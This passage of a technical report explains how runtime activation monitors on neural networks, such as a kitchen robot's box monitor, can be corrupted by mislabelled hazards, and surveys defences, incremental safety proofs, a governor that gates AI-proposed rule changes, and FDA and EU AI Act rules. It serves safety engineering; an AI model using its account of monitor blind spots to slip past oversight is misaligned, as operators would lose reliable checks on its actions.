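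The remedy proposed in the preprint is to judge each addition against a frozen set of known data, which the additions can't influence. With this safeguard, the share of wrong entries stayed at or below 11.1%. It removes the harm but doesn't improve the ranking, because the protected detector ranks inputs exactly as the unchanged one does.

The preprint also proves a limit on any method that has no labels. The unlabelled stream can be identical whether the light on the mugs has changed or new objects that look like unusual mugs have arrived. If a detector must keep false alarms at or below 10% when the light has changed, it can flag at most 69% of the new objects when they make up 5% of the stream. A person who looks at a few of the objects can tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason to use an oracle.

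Correct labels still don't guarantee that an update helps. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested detectors that learn to reconstruct ordinary sensor readings and treat a poor reconstruction as an anomaly. They compared updates on readings that the detector itself judged normal with updates on readings whose true label was normal. Out of 180 combinations of data and settings, 27 showed a clear gain either way, and another 63 did so only with the true labels. The other 90 showed no clear gain even with the true labels, and on one dataset the score fell by 8.75 percentage points on average. The updates improved the reconstructions but didn't reliably help the detectors rank anomalies above normal readings. These detectors retrain network weights, which a box monitor doesn't do when it stretches a bound. Still, an operator who has kept every hazard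 out of the updates has to check separately whether the monitor catches more errors.

### Defences and what they cost

Few of the available defences have been tested on an activation monitor. In the table, "proposal" means that using the defence on such a monitor is supported only by reasoning or by results from other kinds of detector.

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence | Status for activation monitors |
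|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard set that overrides acceptance | false alarms near stored hazards | mixed: a store of unknowns helped Yang and colleagues, a store of defects failed for Abbas and colleagues | proposal |
| Cap on growth per label | several labels for one odd mug | Lukina and colleagues scale down threshold rises, but report precision and not misses | partly tested |
| New small box | more boxes and repeated warnings | Henzinger and colleagues used several boxes per class from the start | tested at construction, not for updates |
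| Second labeller | one more answer per enlargement | calculation | proposal |
| Trial period | old false alarms continue | Kloft and Laskov recommend holding data back | proposal |
| Replay of recorded hazards | storing the pictures | *ASAT* rescores labelled unknowns to set each threshold | proposal |
| Removal by source | good labels go too | calculation | proposal |

A cap can limit how far any one label moves a bound. Suppose the cap is a tenth of the original box's width on that neuron. The odd mug at (0.60, 0.50) then needs four confirmations before the box includes it, while the air fryer would need 25 wrong labels. A second cap should limit each bound's total movement. If no bound may ever move by more than half the original width, the odd mug still fits, but the second neuron's lower bound can't go below 0.42, so the air fryer stays outside the box permanently. The greasy lens would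 reach this limit after six weeks, and someone would have to investigate. In a real layer, odd mugs and hazards may not be so easy to separate.

Abbas and colleagues instead limit additions by how new they are. When a worker confirms a false alarm, their program adds only the image patches that differ enough from everything already in the bank. Without this filter, corrections made detection worse on six kinds of product whose banks were already good, and the filter prevented this for five of them. However, it wouldn't keep out a defect mislabelled as a false alarm, because the defective patches are likely to be the ones that differ most.

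Starting a new small box limits the damage more than stretching the mug box does. If the box around the mislabelled air fryer extends a tenth of the mug box's half-width in each direction, its area is 1/250 of the area stretching would have added. The other view of the air fryer, at (0.47, 0.32), still sets off a warning. The next view of a genuine but odd mug probably does too, so the family is safer but has to answer more questions.

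A second labeller is needed only when the first labeller's answer would enlarge the known region. If each labeller passes 2% of hazards and their mistakes are independent, the second check cuts the expected number of hazards absorbed per 1,000 warnings from 1 to 0.02. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both may be looking at the same bad photograph. If half of the first labeller's mistakes come from photographs that would mislead anybody, the expected number is still about 0.5. The second labeller should therefore get a wider photograph or look at the object itself.

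### Testing an update against known hazards

The program can use the 49 hazards that the oracle recognised to help catch the one it missed. It can store their vectors in a *hazard set* and warn whenever a new vector comes close to one of them, even inside a mug box. Suppose the family correctly labels the view at (0.47, 0.32) as an air fryer on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody labels the view at (0.45, 0.30) as a mug. The two views are only 0.67 apart when measured with the mug cluster's radii. The program should detect the conflict, hold back the update and request the label again.

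The hazard set doesn't remove the need to undo a bad update. If the protected zone extends one cluster radius around Monday's air fryer, it covers only about a quarter of the strip that stretching the box would add. In work on factory defects, Abbas and colleagues report that adding a memory of known defects "fails decisively", and that deleting stored normal patches near a missed defect did almost nothing. Nearly all their improvement came from adding normal examples. The hazard set may work better in a kitchen, because the same air fryer reappears, whereas one scratch on a factory part may look quite unlike the next.

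With replay, the program runs the pictures of all the recorded hazards through the network and the monitor after each update, and reverses the update if the monitor accepts any of them. This takes very little computation. Replay would reverse the update that stretched the box, because the stretched box accepts Monday's air fryer, but it would keep the threshold of 1.25, which still rejects the air fryer.

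Some of the hazards should be reserved for replay and never used to shape an update. Abbas and colleagues found that testing on images a worker had already corrected moves the result towards a perfect score, because those images are now in the bank. If the monitor rejects all 49 fresh hazards in a test, its miss rate is below 6% with 95% confidence, but only if those hazards are a random sample. Recorded hazards are unlikely to be one, because some version of the monitor has already caught most of them.

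A trial period tests the update on new inputs. The old monitor's decisions still apply while the updated one runs beside it, and the program collects every input that the old one rejects and the new one would accept. These are the best inputs to show to the oracle. As in the test with borrowed objects, if 59 independent inputs in a row are harmless, the share of hazards among such inputs is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The family still gets the old false alarms during the trial, and a short trial is likely to miss rare hazards. A hazard that occurs about once a month has only a 21% chance of appearing in a given week. For irreversible actions, the operator may want a proof that the larger region is safe before enlarging it.

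Kloft and Laskov recommend holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the false-alarm rate. *ASAT* replaces its score function only if the new function accepts more known inputs than the old one by a statistical margin, at a threshold chosen to limit the unknown inputs accepted.

### Removing everything from one source

When a source turns out to be unreliable, the operator can use the log to remove all its labels and rebuild the region from the rest. The source might be a person, a camera or a box of crockery that a guest brought. This discards good labels along with the bad ones, and some old false alarms return until somebody labels those inputs again. These are small drawbacks if nobody knows which labels were wrong.

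Limiting how much data each source can supply leaves less to remove later. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, a source that supplies 5% of the data can shift the centre by about a twentieth of a radius on average. A family of three can't keep each person's share of the labels that low, but the program can cap how many examples come from any one object or evening.

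## Keeping a safety proof valid when the known region grows

In some systems, enlarging the known region also affects a safety proof. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a stated region. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region, so an activation monitor checks that each input is inside it while the system runs. A warning means that the proof's assumption no longer holds, and the system has to switch to a fallback, such as stopping.

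Suppose the robot's network also sets the grip force. In the two-neuron example, suppose the layers after the feature layer turn the values v₁ and v₂ into a force of 10v₁ + 100v₂ newtons, and a mug cracks above 56.5 newtons. Within the mug box, the force is highest at the corner (0.52, 0.51), where it is 56.2 newtons. This proves that the grip is safe for every vector in the box, including those that no mug has yet produced.

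The odd mug at (0.60, 0.50) sets off a warning, and the family correctly labels it "mug". The force for this mug would be 56.0 newtons, which is also safe. But if the monitor stretches the box to include the mug, the box gains the corner (0.60, 0.51), where the force is 57.0 newtons, so the proof fails for the new box.

A smaller enlargement would pass. If the builder starts a separate box around the odd mug, with a margin of a tenth of the mug box's half-width in each direction, the force there is at most 56.41 newtons. The builder can also calculate before deployment how far the mug box may grow. The first neuron's upper bound can rise to 0.55 before the force reaches 56.5 newtons, so labels can raise it that far without a new proof.

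The monitor must accept only vectors that the proof covers. This is a problem for the distance monitor of Lukina and colleagues, because its projection drops some directions. The monitor can accept a vector with an extremely unusual value in a dropped direction, so the proof would have to hold for any value there. Simple bounds on every neuron work better for this purpose.

### Reusing the old proof

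Real networks have layers of ReLU neurons after the feature layer, so finding the largest possible output takes a specialised program called a verifier, which can run for a long time. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, asked when engineers can avoid repeating that work. In their setting, a verifier has already proved a network safe for a set of inputs, called the domain. When a monitor finds inputs outside the domain, the engineers enlarge the domain and need to know whether the network is still safe.

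The method reuses bounds saved from the old proof. For each layer, the verifier recorded a range for every neuron and showed that any values within one layer's ranges lead to values within the next layer's ranges. The last layer's ranges lie within the safe outputs. If the enlarged domain produces only values within the old ranges at some layer, the old proof covers the remaining layers.

Cheng and Yan illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. Its first neurons compute

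n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)
n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and a neuron in the second layer computes

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

A simple verifier bounds each neuron separately. Since n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3 and n₃ can be 0, it computes the range [0, 12] for n₄. The engineers then raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. Now n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3.1, the upper bound on n₄ becomes 12.4, and the old proof no longer seems to apply.

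But n₁ and n₂ can't both be 3.1. Neuron n₁ is 3.1 only when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, which makes n₂ zero, and n₂ is 3.1 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1, which makes n₁ zero. An exact solver, which considers the neurons together, finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2, well within [0, 12]. The old proof therefore still holds, as long as the other neurons in the layer also stay within their ranges. The solver had to examine only two layers, no matter how many follow.

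The proof can be reused because the old bound was loose. Before the enlargement, n₄ could reach at most 6, while the proof allowed up to 12. The inputs' upper limit could rise to 4 before n₄ exceeded that bound. If the verifier had recorded the tight range [0, 6], raising the limit to just 1.1 would have broken the proof. A builder who expects the region to grow should therefore save the loosest ranges that still prove the output safe.

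If the values don't fit at the second layer, the engineers can compute new ranges for the enlarged domain one layer at a time. After each layer, they check whether the next layer's values fall within that layer's old ranges, and they can stop at the first layer where the values fit.

A third method uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is ℓ and every added input is within a distance κ of the old domain, the new outputs can fall at most ℓκ outside the old output range. In Cheng and Yan's example, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, the safe range is −10 to 10, ℓ is 100 and κ is 0.02. The new outputs therefore lie between −1 and 10, which is just within the safe range.

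This check takes almost no computation, but it assumes that the output changes at its fastest rate in every direction. In the grip example, ℓ is about 100.5, almost entirely because of the second neuron. Stretching the first neuron's range by 0.08 raises the maximum force by 0.8 newtons, but the Lipschitz bound on that rise is 8 newtons. With a margin of 0.3 newtons, the check would pass only for enlargements up to about 0.003.

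### When the shortcuts fail

All three checks can confirm that an enlargement is safe, but none can show that it is unsafe. When they fail, the engineers have to check whether the network can produce the values outside the old ranges. In the worst case, they can't reuse anything and need a full proof for the enlarged domain.

A full proof attempt can also end with a counterexample or run out of time. In both cases the monitor should keep the old region. A counterexample at a hidden layer, such as the vector (0.60, 0.51), might be one that no real object produces. But unless somebody proves that, the robot shouldn't grip objects on the assumption that the vector never occurs.

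Cheng and Yan tested their method on a tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. A network turned each picture into a point for the car to steer towards. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a hidden layer, added a buffer, and proved the rest of the network safe for those ranges. They then drove the car and enlarged the ranges whenever a picture produced values outside them.

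In four cases, Cheng and Yan checked the enlarged region in 5.27%, 0.72%, 0.16% and 1.34% of the time the original proof took. When they also fine-tuned the network, the check took between 4.19% and 37.52% of that time, counting only the slowest of several parts that can run in parallel. Reusing the original proof worked in every case, so the results don't show how often an operator would need a full proof. They also had to leave out the image-processing layers, largely because the verifiers of the time couldn't handle them.

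### What newer verifiers can reuse

Several later tools reuse parts of earlier proofs, but most address changes other than a growing region. Some handle a network whose weights have changed, such as after retraining. One of these, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, concentrates the search where a counterexample seems most likely. When the known region grows, the network stays the same but the proof must cover a wider set of inputs.

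Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the network fixed and change the question they ask about it. Their verifier searches for an unsafe output by trying combinations of on and off ReLU neurons. When it proves that a combination can't lead to an unsafe output, it records it as a *conflict* and skips it in later searches. In tests on training a safety certificate for spacecraft docking, this cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. The speedup was 1.35-fold for measuring how far a handwritten digit can be altered before the network misclassifies it.

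However, Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse is valid only when the new set of inputs lies inside the old one. For example, suppose that n₄ in Cheng and Yan's small network is unsafe at 6.1 or above. With inputs up to 1, n₄ reaches at most 6 when n₁ is off and n₂ is on, so the verifier records that combination as a conflict. With inputs up to 1.1, n₄ can reach 6.2 under the same combination. A verifier that reused the conflict would skip the only unsafe case and report that the network was safe.

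To find how far a box may grow, the program can still reuse conflicts if it tries the largest enlargement anyone wants first and then narrower ones, since conflicts found in a wider attempt also apply to the narrower ones. It needs to check only the added strip, because the old proof still covers the old box. If the strip is too hard to check all at once, the program can cut it into pieces and reuse the conflicts found for the whole strip in each piece.

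A verifier can also prepare for growth by proving more than is needed now. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies *templates*, which are boxes at a hidden layer that a verifier has widened as far as it can while still proving the output safe. If all the values at that layer in a later verification problem fall inside a template, the verifier can stop there. This is Cheng and Yan's idea with the slack added on purpose. The experiments use altered versions of a single picture rather than a growing known region, so they are indirect evidence here.

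The benefit depends on the template's layer. In a network of L layers, a template at layer k that covers a share ρ of the questions saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of making and checking templates. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 that covers 80% of questions saves about 46%. One at layer 6 that covers 95% saves only about 14%, because little work remains to skip.

Das and colleagues found that templates at fixed layers changed verification speed by amounts ranging from 1.91 times as fast to 14% slower. On one network for handwritten digits, the fixed templates covered only 0.5% of questions and slowed the verifier down. Their own tool, which chooses the layers after trying 200 sample questions, covered 88.7% on the same network and made verification 1.17 times as fast. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed choice, and it mostly avoided slowdowns by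 not using templates where they wouldn't help.

Das and colleagues trace much of the variation to ReLU neurons that can be either on or off within a box. The verifier has to allow for both, which loosens every later bound. A template that covers many different questions usually includes more of these neurons, and so should a known region that grows over many months. Past some size, this kind of verifier will fail to prove the region safe even if it is safe.

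### A region of pictures or a region of hidden values

Engineers can define a proof's region by the network's inputs or by its hidden values. A typical input region contains every picture whose pixels each differ by at most a small amount from those of a given photograph. A proof for that region covers the whole network, from pixels to output. But such regions are tiny compared with the range of pictures a robot sees. Turning a mug by a few degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so the new picture is outside the region even though nothing important has changed.

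A region at a hidden layer can cover many views of many mugs, and the monitor reads the same values that the proof uses. The proof covers only the layers after the hidden layer, and it guarantees a safe output for every vector in the region, whatever object produced it. If an air fryer's vector falls in the mug box, the robot will still grip with at most 56.2 newtons.

The proof doesn't show that the air fryer is a mug, or that 56.2 newtons is a safe force for an air fryer. In Cheng and Yan's car, an image of a wall could produce familiar hidden values and a steering point within the permitted range, and the car would drive into the wall. The proof is only as useful as its definition of a safe output, and that definition has to come from an analysis of the whole machine.

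If the builder retrains only the layers before the feature layer, a proof about the later layers is still true, but the feature values for mugs may no longer fall in the region it covers. Cheng and Yan avoided this problem by freezing the image-processing layers during fine-tuning. A proof that starts from the pixels becomes invalid as soon as any weight changes.

### A gate between the label and the monitor

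Since a correct label isn't enough, the program shouldn't let it change the live monitor directly. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Store the picture, its label and its activation vector at once, so that nothing is lost if the later steps take days.
2. Keep the fallback active, and go on rejecting the odd mug even though its label has arrived.
3. Propose a specific enlargement, such as a new small box, and freeze it.
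4. Prove that the output is safe throughout the added space, starting with the cheapest check. Use a trial on new inputs to test what the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the accepted predictions are correct.
5. Switch to the new region for the next input, and record its version number with every later decision.

*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) develops such a gate for a different kind of monitor, which checks rules about timing. A hospital might require, for example, that a nurse respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set period. An AI program proposes changes to the rule, and a separate program, the governor, decides whether to adopt them. The governor's guarantees don't depend on the quality of the proposals.

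The governor first checks that the proposal leaves the protected parts of the rule unchanged and stays within limits set by the designer. It then tests the proposal only on alarms that occur after it was chosen, because the proposer may have picked a rule that happened to fit earlier ones. The old rule stays in force during the test, and after the switch it still applies to alarms that began under it. An object already in the robot's gripper therefore stays under the version that approved the grip.

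The title refers to a failure that these structural checks miss, in which a proposal has a high overall success rate but fails in the cases that matter most. Lanotte simulated 30,000 alarms, a tenth of them critical, and a proposal to allow a longer response time. Under the proposed rule, 95.3% of all alarms got a response in time, but only 60.8% of the critical ones did. A test of the overall rate approved the change after 3,321 alarms, while a test that also required 90% success on critical alarms never approved it.

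An enlarged mug region could hide the same problem. If 1% of the newly accepted objects are thin glasses and the robot breaks all of them, its success rate on the new objects can still be 99%. The operator should name the critical groups in advance and test each one separately.

Lanotte's test needs 928 successes without a failure to show at least 90% success in a critical group. If 1% of cases are critical, that takes about 92,800 cases, or six months for a robot that handles 500 objects a day. If the cases were independent and tested only once, at a time fixed in advance, 42 successes in a row would give the same confidence. Part of the difference comes from checking after every case, as with the threshold rule of Vishwakarma and colleagues. The rest comes from allowing the success rate to vary over time.

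Checking repeatedly without this adjustment is risky. In another simulation, the true success rate was 89.9%, below the required 90%. When an ordinary test was repeated after each new case, the proposal wrongly passed in 190 of 1,000 runs. It never passed either of the two adjusted tests. Lanotte also limits the total risk over many changes by dividing a fixed error budget among them, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on.

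The approval covers only the cases used in the test. If the household changes afterwards, the success rate can fall. A proof over a region doesn't have this weakness, as long as the weights stay the same and the monitor keeps checking the region. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because the proof limits the output and the trial measures whether the output is right. Lanotte's scheme allows only one candidate per version, so a proposal that never passes can block all later ones.

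### Checking the declared operating conditions separately

Engineers also declare the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight or a maximum speed, and they can often measure these without the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the network detects a runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The declared conditions include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and limits on the aircraft's angles. Navigation sensors could supply the distance and angles.

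The experiment compares three monitors. The first checks the declared position and angles. The second compares simple properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training pictures. The third is a box monitor on the network's last layer before the output. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test pictures. The table gives each result as a share of all pictures.

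| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| declared conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| picture properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| declared conditions and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| all three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The condition check and the boxes caught mostly different errors, since together they rejected 7.4% and their separate results add up to 8.6%. This is a good reason to keep both. But all three together still accepted about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all pictures, which the paper considers insufficient for safety-critical use.

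A separate check also keeps labels from changing the declared conditions. If a person confirms that a picture shows a runway, the box monitor may learn to accept it, but the aircraft could still be at an angle from which it can't land safely, so the label shouldn't widen the range of permitted angles. In the kitchen, a temperature limit would keep the robot from picking up the mug of boiling tea, even after the family had labelled it.

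The condition check couldn't detect blur, fog or noise that the experimenters added to the pictures, because the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same. The monitor of picture properties caught most of the resulting errors in many of these tests, but it also rejected many pictures that the network had handled correctly.

### What regulators ask of systems that change in use

Regulators have begun to let manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Congress added this option to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, as section 515C.

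The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. For a monitor on a network that reads medical scans, the plan could state how far each bound may move, who labels the flagged scans, which proofs and tests an enlargement requires, and how the manufacturer would reverse it.

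Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. An active monitor can create such a loop if it shows the oracle the network's answer. If the oracle is a tired person, they may agree with a wrong answer of "mug", and the monitor then accepts more objects that the network wrongly calls mugs.

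Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

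An outer region proved before deployment would precisely describe a planned change, though neither the FDA's guidance nor these two articles require a formal proof. In the grip example, the builder could declare that labels may raise the first neuron's upper bound from 0.52 to 0.55. A mug at 0.54 would then need only the tests in the plan. Accepting the odd mug at 0.60 would require a new proof, and the manufacturer would have to work out whether it also requires a new assessment.
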